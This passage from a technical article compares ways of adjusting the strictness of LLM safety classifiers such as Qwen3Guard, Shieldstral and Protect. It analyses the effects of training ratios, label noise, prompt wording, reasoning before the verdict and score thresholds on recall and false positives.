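4. The developers then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

The swap means that no model judges its own training examples, whose labels it may simply have learned by heart.

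If a balanced model gave the car-door question a score of 0.40, training with two unsafe examples for every safe one would raise the score to 0.57, and training with the reverse ratio would lower it to 0.25. The two retrained models would disagree about whether the question is safe, so it would be labeled "controversial".

With these invented ratios, and under the ideal conditions of the Bayes calculation, the conflicting items are exactly those that a balanced model scores between 0.333 and 0.667. Using one balanced model per half and two thresholds would find the same items with two training runs instead of four. But real training runs also differ by chance. Byrd and Lipton's image networks often disagreed with each other even with the same class weights, so some "controversial" labels may come from unstable training rather than a disputed policy. Training two models at the same ratio and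 counting their conflicts would show how many labels this affects.

The developers contradict themselves in describing the second step. They first write that more safe examples make a model more permissive, and then that the strict model was the one trained on extra safe examples. Bayes' rule supports the first statement, so the second probably swaps the two models. No correction appears in the news on Qwen's project page, which ends on 16 October 2025, or in the titles of the nine discussion threads on Qwen's page for the smallest model. The error should not affect which items were labelled "controversial", because two verdicts conflict whichever model is called "strict".

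### From three labels to two

Software that either blocks or passes a prompt needs two outcomes, so the user chooses how to treat the third label, "controversial". Strict mode treats it as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. Alibaba Cloud presents this as a way to adjust strictness on demand. In Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, the choice is a single setting, according to the *qwen3 guard* documentation page.

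The same library also returns a score, but this is just the label written as a number: 0 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 1 for "unsafe". Moving a threshold along that scale can reproduce the two modes but cannot create a third. Finding out whether the probabilities behind the labels could offer finer control requires experiments with thresholds.

Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which checks an answer while a chatbot is still writing it, has another strictness setting in its training labels. To find where an answer turns unsafe, the developers cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. They labelled a token unsafe if the ordinary Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of the continuations and a second model, which saw only the text so far, also judged that text unsafe. They chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot tests. This threshold helps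 set the labels before training, so changing it would mean relabelling the data and retraining the model.

### Neither mode wins everywhere

The table gives F1, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts. The averages for each mode follow from the individual scores.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
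| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The developers' headline average F1 for this model is 90.0, higher than either column, because they took the better mode on each benchmark. A company deploying the model can't do that in advance, because finding the better mode requires scoring both against correct labels, which live traffic lacks. It could label a sample of its own traffic and choose one mode, but it should then compare other classifiers against an F1 nearer 86 than 90.

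The developers also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label. On prompts, this two-label model averaged 85.8 across the same seven benchmarks. The three-label model averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each benchmark, so the third label raised the average only when the mode could be switched between benchmarks. On responses, strict mode alone did slightly better than the two-label model, averaging 83.1 against 82.2.

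Switching modes can still help a user who knows which mode suits their policy, but the better mode is hard to guess even from results on similar benchmarks. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of multilingual prompts, the developers found strict mode far better. The 8B model's F1 on the English prompts was 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode, and the gap was wider in many other languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard model, reports the opposite result on a multilingual test. The same 8B model averaged 78.9 in strict mode and 87.1 in loose mode, and loose mode was ahead in all ten languages listed separately.

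In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) also scored Qwen3Guard by its better mode when comparing it with a guard model they had trained to run on their proposed chip. This favors Qwen3Guard if the aim is to predict how it will perform with one fixed setting.

### Misses and false alarms in each mode

F1 combines false positives and false negatives, which a developer needs to see separately. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 on the paper's own benchmark and the number of safe items the model flagged. Recall and precision can be calculated from those two figures and the size of the benchmark.

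| Content | Mode | F1 | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Strict | 78.4% | 29.3% | 86% | 72% |
| Requests | Loose | 64.0% | 5.9% | 50% | 88% |
| Responses | Strict | 73.9% | 6.4% | 71% | 78% |
| Responses | Loose | 64.1% | 1.7% | 50% | 90% |

Loose mode misses half of the harmful requests, and strict mode flags more than a quarter of the harmless ones. A developer who could tolerate false alarms on 10% of harmless requests has no label setting for that rate. Some of the errors are differences of policy, because Qwen3Guard's built-in rules differ from the benchmark's. The benchmark also deliberately includes many grey-area requests. On HarmBench, whose prompts are all harmful, the loose-mode F1 of 98.5 corresponds to a recall of 97%.

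The two modes differ only in how they treat items labelled "controversial", so subtracting one mode's counts from the other's shows how many harmful and harmless items have that label. Among requests, it covers roughly 534 harmful items and 402 harmless ones, or 36% of all harmful requests and 23% of all harmless ones. Seeing the label therefore multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by only about 1.5, compared with about 8.5 for the "unsafe" label. For responses, "controversial" is more informative and multiplies the odds by about 4.4.

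This has a large effect when harm is rare. If 1% of requests were harmful and the rates stayed the same, switching from loose to strict mode would add about 64 false alarms for every extra harmful request caught. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer grey-area requests than the benchmark, which would lower that number. But this model family often flags harmless prompts that look harmful. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison, Qwen3Guard flagged between 72.7% and 82.2% of the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of such prompts.

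Qwen3Guard's developers argue that the reversals between benchmarks come from labeling policy, with Aegis's strict labels and OpenAI Moderation's permissive ones each suiting a different mode. The share of unsafe items could also produce a reversal. With the recall and false positive rates for requests in the table above, strict mode has the higher F1 only when more than about 21% of the items are unsafe. At 7%, close to the share in ToxicChat, F1 would be 0.30 in strict mode and 0.44 in loose mode, without any change in labeling policy.

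So loose mode's win on ToxicChat doesn't by itself show that its labels are permissive. The developers' explanation has more support on OpenAI Moderation. Ovalle and colleagues count 522 unsafe prompts among that dataset's 1,680, or 31%. That share should slightly favour strict mode, but loose mode won by 12.5 points.

### Training at a low unsafe rate

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose training models were intermediate tools, and the comparisons above are between modes of a finished model. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared training sets more directly. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan, of which 7.18% were unsafe. This model produced about one fifth as many false positives as a model trained on a balanced set, and just over one ninth as many as a model trained on a balanced set that left out machine-written unsafe prompts.

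Bayes' rule predicts that false positives should fall. Going from a balanced set to almost 13 safe examples for each unsafe one subtracts about 2.56 from every item's log-odds, which is equivalent to raising the threshold on the balanced model from 0.5 to 0.93. But the same shift should also lower recall, so a drop in false positives doesn't show that the model got better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The training sets probably also differed in more than their ratio. If the researchers balanced the data by dropping safe prompts, the balanced model was trained on far fewer examples of harmless Taiwanese slang.

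The safe prompts were also easy, because the researchers drew them from texts that two automatic moderation services had already scored as low in toxicity. They report a false positive rate 0.037 lower than that of the strongest competing guard model, a 94.9% reduction, from about 3.9% to 0.2%. They had set aside 1,867 prompts for testing, of which roughly 1,730 would be safe at the same class ratio. If the comparison used those prompts, 0.2% is three or four false alarms, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the reported reduction.

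Chu and colleagues describe the 7.18% rate as natural because it resembles the rate in ToxicChat, but the rate in their own chat logs appears to be much lower. Among the 21,012 prompts left after removing duplicates, automatic screening followed by human review found 48 unsafe ones, or 0.2%. The screening may have missed some, but hardly enough to bring the rate to 7%. Most of the unsafe examples in their data came instead from a discussion forum or from a language model that rewrote harmless prompts into harmful ones. So even a training set meant to mirror real traffic can reflect a choice about how strict the classifier should be.

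### Random label errors barely move the boundary

A developer can also move the boundary by relabeling existing examples. The effect depends on whether the labels are changed equally in both directions.

To test the effect of random label errors, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, flipped a random share of the labels in 127,465 training examples and trained two models on them. One was LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the whole text at once and picks a label without generating text. The other was T5, a smaller model that writes its verdict as text. The figures are F1 in percent, averaged over the detection of harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

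| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 F1 points for each 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost about 1.55. The LeanGuard results come from one random seed, but three seeds on clean data had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the downward trend is unlikely to be chance. Training LeanGuard on a quarter of the data with no labels flipped gave an F1 of 81.43, about the same as training it on all the data with 20% of the labels flipped.

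The small loss makes sense mathematically. Suppose an item has a true probability $p$ of being unsafe and the developer flips each label with probability $\eta$. The probability that its training label is "unsafe" becomes

$$q = (1-2\eta)\,p + \eta$$

For any $\eta$ below 0.5, $q$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is. Random flips therefore leave the ideal boundary unchanged and only make it harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

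Label noise affects the scores more than the verdicts. With 30% of labels flipped, an item that is unsafe with 90% probability would get an ideal score of 0.66, and no item would score above 0.7. The verdicts would hardly change, but a threshold of 0.9 would flag nothing. Na's noise test measured only F1, so it is evidence that the verdicts are robust, but not that the scores are. For a developer who plans to set a threshold afterwards, this kind of noise may matter much more than the 0.8-point difference in F1 suggests.

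### One-sided errors do move it

Real labelling errors are seldom symmetric. If annotators call a share $a$ of the safe items "unsafe" and a share $b$ of the unsafe items "safe", a model trained on their labels has its boundary at

$$p = \frac{0.5-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, this gives 0.286. A model trained on such labels would flag anything with more than a 28.6% chance of really being unsafe, as if the developer had lowered the threshold.

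Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, found errors of this one-sided kind. Protect is a commercial guard model from FutureAGI that covers toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The developers had collected public data sets in which many labels seemed to depend on keywords rather than on what a text meant. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, reason about each item and propose a new label, and they checked samples by hand.

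Gemini changed 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts. It changed 9,738 from "failed" (unsafe) to "passed" (safe) and only 341 the other way, which lowered the share labelled "failed" by 19.5 percentage points. Of the texts that Gemini labelled "passed", between 27% and 36% were originally labelled "failed", depending on whether the paper's class counts date from before or after the relabelling. If those errors had been random, training a model on the original labels would have had the same effect as training it on the new ones and setting its threshold between 0.23 and 0.33.

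The errors in the keyword labels weren't random, though. A model trained on those labels learns to give harmless texts a high score if they contain a rude word. Correct labels can change how the model ranks these texts, but adjusting the threshold can't.

For images, the developers did the opposite. Their policy let an image's label change from "passed" to "failed" but never back, which allowed 1,353 of Gemini's proposed changes and ruled out 2,104. The rule for accepting corrections made the text labels more lenient and the image labels stricter. Avinash and colleagues fairly describe the image policy as conservative, but it was also a decision about strictness made before training began.

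The paper doesn't compare Protect with a model trained on the old labels, so it is unknown whether the new ones made it more accurate. It does compare the finished model with other guard models. On toxic text, for example, Protect's F1 for violations was 82.7%, compared with 68.7% for WildGuard, an open guard model. But the 48,218 texts equal the training and test sets combined, so Gemini apparently relabelled the test set as well. Part of Protect's lead may therefore come from having learned Gemini's standard for a violation. Avinash and colleagues cite controlled studies in which ignoring the context led to wrong labels for about 5% of posts. Gemini's 20.9% is about four times that, which could mean that the public labels were unusually poor or that Gemini was applying a more lenient policy.

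Qwen3Guard does report results before and after label cleaning. After creating the "controversial" label, its developers filtered out noisy annotations using distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. For the 4B model, average F1 on prompts rose by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, while average F1 on responses rose by 0.50 and 0.76. Nearly all of the strict-mode gain on prompts came from ToxicChat. These gains are small, but they are weak evidence about Protect, whose labels may have needed more correction.

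Agreement between a model and human annotators gives some idea of how many errors remain after this kind of labelling. The panel of language models that labelled the training data for Iris Content Guard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The disagreement rates, 12% and 17%, are within the range of Na's experiment, but a model's disagreements with people probably follow a pattern, so they could shift the classifier's boundary in a way that Na's random flips could not.

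### Retraining without a threshold control

These experiments give good evidence that training data moves the boundary, but they don't show whether a developer needs to retrain to move it. To find out, the developer could adjust the original model's threshold until its false positive rate matches the retrained model's, then compare their recall on the same test items. If recall is equal, adjusting the threshold would have achieved the same result with much less work. If the retrained model has higher recall, the new data improved the model's ability to rank harmful items above harmless ones.

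A natural first test would be to raise the threshold on Qwen3Guard's two-label version. Its F1 on OpenAI Moderation was 70.2, while the three-label model reached 80.2 in loose mode, and a higher threshold might close all or only part of that gap. For TWGuard, the corresponding test is to raise the balanced model's threshold to about 0.93 and see whether the fivefold difference in false positives disappears. Both tests need only scores from models the developers had already trained, whereas creating Qwen3Guard's third label took four extra models and new labels for more than a million items.

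## Experiments that change the instructions or the form of the answer

A developer can also change a guard model's verdicts without retraining by editing the prompt template. The developer can change the instructions, by telling the model to be more cautious or giving it a different policy. The developer can also change the answer format, so that the model gives its verdict immediately or writes out its reasoning first. Either edit can change the gap between the two label logits, which affects both the printed label and the unsafe score. The evidence is strongest for answer format. In one fine-tuned classifier, reasoning before the verdict cut recall by about two thirds when false alarms were kept below 1%.

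### Writing the strictness into the prompt

The template for Shieldstral, a guard model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, has a field for strictness. Each request contains an instruction, a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the text or image to judge. In the model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the sample instruction ends with "Apply a low tolerance threshold", and the sample question is whether the content promotes physical violence. The model outputs a single token, and the software computes a score from the "yes" and "no" logits.

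Despite its wording, the instruction can only work by changing the score, because the software still flags whatever scores above 0.5. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a guide for developers, shows the effect of changing the threshold itself on a children's education platform. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 flag it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it pass. That score is only 0.12 above the default threshold in log-odds, so an instruction that shifted the logits even slightly could reverse the default verdict.

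The effects of the instruction and the threshold also combine. A developer who asks for low tolerance and lowers the threshold to 0.3 makes the classifier stricter in two ways, so its strictness can't be judged from the threshold alone. Mistral recommends keeping the instruction constant across a product, which also allows scores to be compared against the same threshold.

The phrase's effect on the score depends on what the model learned from it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing each source of training data with instructions of a set strictness. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety rules, came with strict instructions, general safety data with moderate ones, and ratings of response quality with lenient ones. A language model paraphrased the instructions, and each training example included one paraphrase chosen at random.

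This ties the strictness level to the kind of text. The model could learn that "strict" goes with jailbreaks without learning to judge the same text differently under strict and lenient instructions. The strictness instruction probably still has some effect. If strict instructions accompanied a larger share of unsafe examples, then by Bayes' rule they should raise the log-odds of an unsafe verdict. But the size of that effect would depend on which datasets the developers used. A simple test would be to run the same texts under all three levels and count the flags. The main Shieldstral benchmarks vary the policy question instead.

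*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested a more exact instruction by telling models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain, from 60% to 99%. For each wording, the researchers set the threshold so that no more than 1% of safe items were wrongly flagged, and measured recall.

If the instruction only lowered every item's log-odds by the same amount, recall would not change, because the threshold would move down with the scores. The results were close to this when the models answered directly, with recall stable or modestly higher. When the models reasoned first, asking for 90% certainty raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, so the instruction improved the ranking in those cases. The test measured recall only at the 1% limit, so it can't show whether asking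 for 90% certainty has the same effect as a threshold of 0.9. Researchers have also tried much longer instructions, such as scoring rubrics, on the FlexBench benchmark.

### Changing the policy

Instructions can also change the question a classifier answers, which a threshold can't do. In an example from Mistral's guide, Shieldstral answers three questions about the same message, an insult followed by a vague threat. The message scores 0.007 for hate speech, 0.798 for threats and 0.998 for harassment. A company that decides to forbid medical advice could therefore write a new question for such a model before collecting new training examples.

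Changing the question works only if the model has learned to use it. Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appeared twice in the training data, once with a question about the broken policy and the answer "yes", and once with a question about the related policy and the answer "no". The text is the same both times, so the model has to rely on the question.

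They tested three stages of training on policies they had designed separately. The false positive rates here are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision.

| Training | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46.0% | 90.8% | about 8% |
| Public data and rewritten pairs | 95.0% | 75.9% | about 53% |
| Blend of both models and a general-purpose one | 85.7% | 92.0% | about 13% |

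The negative examples in this test break a related policy, so a false positive usually means the model detected a real violation but matched it to the wrong policy. This is harder than telling harmful text from harmless text. The rewritten pairs made the model much more likely to answer "yes", and blending the weights reversed much of that increase. All the comparisons appear to use the standard threshold, so it is unclear how much of each change a different threshold could have produced.

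On the final test set, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard model released in 2025 that reads a written policy and reasons before it gives a label. *YuFeng-XGuard*, which describes Alibaba's guard model, tested the same OpenAI model on two other kinds of policy change, where it performed less well.

| Policy change | Model | Recall | Precision |
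|---|---|---|---|
| New rules for an online shop | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 64% | 99% |
| New rules for an online shop | YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% |
| Existing categories widened or narrowed | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 95% | 52% |
| Existing categories widened or narrowed | YuFeng-XGuard | 89% | 65% |

Both models mostly missed violations when the rules were new and mostly raised false alarms when existing categories changed. If half the items in the second test broke the revised policy, the OpenAI model flagged about 88% of the permitted ones and YuFeng-XGuard about 48%. A plausible reason for these false alarms is that guard models keep flagging content they were trained to flag, even after the instructions allow it. Separate results for widened and narrowed categories would test this.

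YuFeng-XGuard had an advantage in these tests because its training included similar tasks. A language model wrote rules for existing examples, and some of these rules deliberately reversed the original verdict. The classifier therefore learns that changing the rules can change the verdict on a text, which avoids the weakness in Shieldstral's strictness levels. Applied to strictness, the method would use each borderline text twice, once with a strict instruction and the label "unsafe" and once with a lenient instruction and the label "safe".

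*LLaVAShield* (2025), a guard model for conversations with images, passed an easier test. Its prompt lists the active policies, and its verdict changed to "safe" when the researchers removed every policy that a conversation might have broken. Removing a whole policy is a much clearer signal than narrowing one, so this result doesn't conflict with the false alarms above.

### Different wording, different scores

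Two templates can mean the same thing and still produce different scores. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says the developers varied the wording of instructions and questions so that the model would generalise across phrasing. They also varied the way the template marks who is speaking in a conversation. But their test of new policies uses one fixed, handwritten question for each category, so it can't show how well the variation worked.

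Asking whether an image is safe, instead of whether it is harmful, reverses the score, because the software computes the probability of "yes" either way. About 30% of the questions that Calvi and colleagues generated for images are worded like this. A developer who phrases the policy this way has to subtract the score from 1 before applying a threshold.

Chegini and colleagues indirectly measured the effect of wording by running QwQ-32B with two prompts. One asked for a classification, and the other also asked for a confidence number from 0 to 100. They computed scores from the label tokens in both cases. The table gives recall with false positives held to 1%.

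| Test set | Direct answer, label only | Direct answer, label and confidence | Reasoning first, label only | Reasoning first, label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 31.5% | 39.7% | 13.8% | 31.5% |
| HarmBench responses | 24.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| XSTest responses | 91.0% | 94.9% | 25.6% | 73.1% |
| Average of all nine sets | 31.7% | 30.6% | 8.1% | 16.8% |

For direct answers, the averages are almost equal, but recall on HarmBench fell by more than half with the second prompt. With reasoning, average recall doubled. These prompts aren't true paraphrases, since one asks for an extra number, and some of the test sets are small. AegisSafetyTest has 359 items, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows about one, and a single safe item with a high score can change recall greatly. A developer would still be wise to choose the threshold after settling the template and to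 check it again after every edit. Researchers can also give the model a blank input to estimate the bias that the template itself adds.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The main experiment in *Reasoning's Razor* changed only whether a model reasoned before answering. Chegini and colleagues ran eight general-purpose models without further training. Five were ordinary language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The other three, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, normally reason before they answer. The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GuardReasoner data, a set of safety examples with written reasoning.

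The safety tests used prompts from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTest, and responses from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest. Parallel tests covered hallucination detection, which here means deciding whether a source document supports an answer.

To get a score without reasoning, the software added the opening of the answer field to the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to be the label. It then read the logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe". To get a score with reasoning, it let the model write its reasoning first, then added the same opening and read the same two logits.

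At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning raised the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. With reasoning, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items, which matches the earlier accuracy figure by coincidence, and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. The researchers don't report recall or false positive rates without reasoning, but they give some counts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of those errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453. A developer who takes the printed label as final therefore has good reason to let such a model reason first.

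The result reverses when the developer needs few false alarms. The table gives the fine-tuned classifier's average recall on the safety tests.

| Limit on false positives | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

This classifier's average AUROC was also higher without reasoning (0.884) than with it (0.855). So it ranked items better when it answered directly, even though its default verdicts were less accurate. This suggests that 0.5 was a poor threshold for the direct answers.

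On OpenAI Moderation, the classifier was more accurate with reasoning (81.4%) than without it (66.6%), but only because nobody had adjusted the threshold. About 31% of the prompts are unsafe, and without reasoning the classifier caught 74.9% of them at a 5% false positive rate, which gives an accuracy of about 89%. With reasoning, accuracy at the same false positive rate is about 83%. The default threshold may have worked poorly without reasoning partly because the fine-tuning examples all included reasoning, so none trained the classifier to answer directly.

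All eight models without fine-tuning also had higher average recall on the safety tests when they did not reason, with false positives held to 1%. The difference ranged from about 2 points for Qwen2.5-14B to nearly 24 for K2-Think. Reasoning had a less consistent effect on default accuracy. It made the smallest Llama 11 points more accurate, but made the larger Llama and DeepSeek-R1 slightly less accurate.

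In hallucination detection, the pattern held for Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned for that task. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 46.5% to 35.4%. The pattern failed for QwQ-32B on CovidQA, one of the test sets, where recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, the model's default false positive rate there was only 2.4%, so it made few confident errors that would reduce recall at a strict threshold.

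### Why the score no longer shows doubt

A score read after reasoning answers a different question from a score read directly. Let $r$ be a piece of reasoning that the model might write about a text $x$. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x, r)$$

The probability on the left averages over all the reasoning the model might have written. A score read after the reasoning is only the last factor, $P(\text{unsafe}\mid x, r)$, for the one piece of reasoning the model actually wrote.

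Suppose that, for the earlier question about opening a car door without the key, the model's reasoning concludes in 40% of runs that the user is a thief and in 60% that the user is a locked-out owner. After either conclusion, the label is nearly certain, so the score is about 0.99 or 0.01. The average over many runs would be about 0.40, but a single run gives one of the extremes, and you can't tell from that score that another run could have gone the other way.

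Chegini and colleagues tracked this process by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the label probabilities. For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, the unsafe score rose from 0.09 to 0.99. Averaged over false positives, the score rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Some of that rise is inevitable, because the average includes only safe items that ended above 0.5. The distribution of all the scores is better evidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

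Confident errors reduce recall most when the limit on false positives is strict. If more than 1% of safe items score as high as the most obviously harmful ones, a 1% limit forces the threshold above nearly all scores. This happened on HarmBench, where the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning caught 89.0% of unsafe responses by default but flagged 44.1% of safe ones, and its recall fell to zero at the 1% limit. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

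Na found a similar gap with LeanGuard, the 395-million-parameter classifier from the experiment with flipped labels. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, and a guard model that reasons first caught 10.1%. The figures are close to Apple's 40.0% and 13.8%, and both studies used GuardReasoner data. But LeanGuard also has a different architecture, so the lack of reasoning may not explain its entire lead.

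In a more controlled comparison, Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama with and without reasoning, but measured only F1. The scores were practically the same with reasoning (81.35) and without it (81.42). With T5, a smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 by 7 points. Measuring recall at the 1% limit for the two Llama versions would separate the effect of reasoning from that of architecture.

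The two studies differ on when the model reaches its verdict. When Na resampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. A simple probe of the model's internal activations gave about the same confidence, 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the end. On Na's account, the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. Averaging over several runs might then recover little of the lost detail, because most runs would agree, and it would multiply the computation required. Na estimates that a single reasoning pass already takes about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard.

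### Stated confidence and averaged scores

Another way to get a score from a reasoning model is to ask it to state its confidence. Chegini and colleagues compared QwQ-32B's stated confidence with the score from its label tokens, using the same prompt for both. The table gives average recall on the safety tests at a 1% false positive rate.

| Source of the score | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
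|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

For direct answers, stated confidence did far worse than token probabilities and had zero recall on five of the nine test sets. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but the model used too few values when stating its confidence. If it gives 3% of safe items a confidence of 100 that they are unsafe, any threshold that flags unsafe items with that score also flags those safe items, which pushes the false positive rate above 1%. Token probabilities have many more possible values, so a threshold can separate items that would have the same stated confidence.

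When the model reasons before answering, the difference between stated confidence and token probabilities nearly disappears. Stated confidence did better on three test sets, including OpenAI Moderation, where its recall was 29.0%, compared with 6.7% for the token score. The evidence supports the researchers' general preference for token probabilities well when models answer directly, but much less when they reason first.

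Their more successful remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two token scores. The reasoning score is usually near 0 or 1, so in effect it sorts items into two groups, and the direct score ranks the items within each group. Suppose two prompts both score 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.9 and 0.4 when the model answers directly. Their averages are about 0.95 and 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 can separate them.

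In the safety tests of the five ordinary language models, the average's recall at the 1% limit was at least as high as the better single method's for three models and within about 3 points of it for the other two. Its accuracy was never more than about a point below the better method's. On CovidQA, the average raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, compared with 70.6% for reasoning alone. However, the developer still has to generate the reasoning and must also run the model a second time.

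### Explaining the verdict afterwards

Many companies want an explanation for users or auditors, but it can come after the verdict. Avinash and colleagues compared four answer formats when they developed Protect. They trained a separate version for each combination of format and type of harm. The table gives the F1 for violations, in percent, across text, images and audio.

| Answer format | Toxicity | Sexism | Privacy | Prompt injection |
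|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 83.9 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 95.8 |
| Label, then explanation | 81.2 | 90.7 | 65.1 | 94.5 |
| Reasoning, then label | 80.0 | 87.2 | 60.5 | 93.6 |
| Reasoning, label, then explanation | 80.2 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 93.7 |

Both formats that begin with the label beat both formats that begin with reasoning. The differences are often small, and without repeated training runs some of them could be chance, but the order of the two groups is the same for all four types of harm. The developers read some of the outputs and thought that the reasoning models tended to "overthink", following speculative lines of argument to a worse verdict. When the explanation comes after the label, software can also block a prompt while the model is still writing. For text, the median delay was 65 milliseconds for the label and 653 for the complete answer.

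*YuFeng-XGuard* found that whether the verdict should come before or after the explanation depends on how the model is trained. It compared the two orders on eight groups of benchmarks. After ordinary fine-tuning, verdict-first answers had the higher F1 in all eight groups, averaging 79.3 against 78.0. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and categories, explanation-first answers had the higher F1 in six of the eight groups and averaged 80.2 against 79.7. This suggests that Protect's weaker results with reasoning may partly come from training the model to imitate written reasoning without rewarding reasoning that led to the right answer. Neither experiment measured recall at a strict false positive limit, so reinforcement learning may not solve the problem of overconfident scores.

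The first token the released YuFeng-XGuard outputs is its verdict, either "safe" or one of 28 harm categories. An explanation follows only if requested. The score is the probability of the chosen category, and each category can have its own threshold. In the benchmarks, the developers used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

This rule can make the model more lenient than its printed label, but not stricter. Suppose "safe" has a probability of 40% and three harm categories have 20% each. Harm has a total probability of 60%, but "safe" is the most probable single token, so the text passes whatever the thresholds are. If the score were instead the sum of the harm probabilities, a developer could use an ordinary threshold to make the model either stricter or more lenient.

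Reasoning first still helps when the policy is unfamiliar. In the same developers' test with new rules for an online shop, Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, caught 32% of violations when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned first. Almost none of its flags were false alarms in either case. Reasoning may help more here because the model has to compare the text with rules it has never seen, whereas the safety benchmarks in the Apple study cover familiar kinds of harm. A developer who changes policies often may therefore need reasoning to reach verdicts and a direct score to set the threshold. The averaged score could in principle provide both, but Chegini and colleagues tested it only on fixed tasks.

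## Experiments that move the threshold of a finished model

Moving the threshold changes neither the model nor the prompt template, so any change in the verdicts comes from strictness alone. Thresholds are also easy to test, because the model only has to score a set of labelled texts once, and researchers can then calculate recall and precision at every cut-off. A vendor argued early on for tuning guard models this way, but without such a test. In a later experiment, the usual threshold of 0.5 was much too high for two well-known guard models, at least for achieving a high F1.

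### A threshold for every request

In *OpenGuardrails* (October 2025), Thomas Wang and Haowen Li make the vendor's case for adjustable thresholds. Their guard model begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so the software can compute an unsafe score from the first token. Each request can set its own threshold and list of forbidden categories without retraining or restarting the model. In their example, a bank concentrates on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site turns off the political category. Qwen3Guard has only a strict and a loose mode, which treat every "controversial" item alike. Wang and Li argue that this forces a company to accept or reject all of these items together, or pay people to review them.

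A continuous setting gives more control than two modes, but the presets are confusing. The paper lists a "low" threshold of 0.3, a "medium" one of 0.5 and a "high" one of 0.7. It also offers low, medium and high sensitivity, but high sensitivity requires a low threshold because it means acting on weaker signs of harm. An administrator who picks "high" to catch more harm could end up with the most lenient setting. The car-door question, with its invented score of 0.40, would fail only at the "low" threshold.

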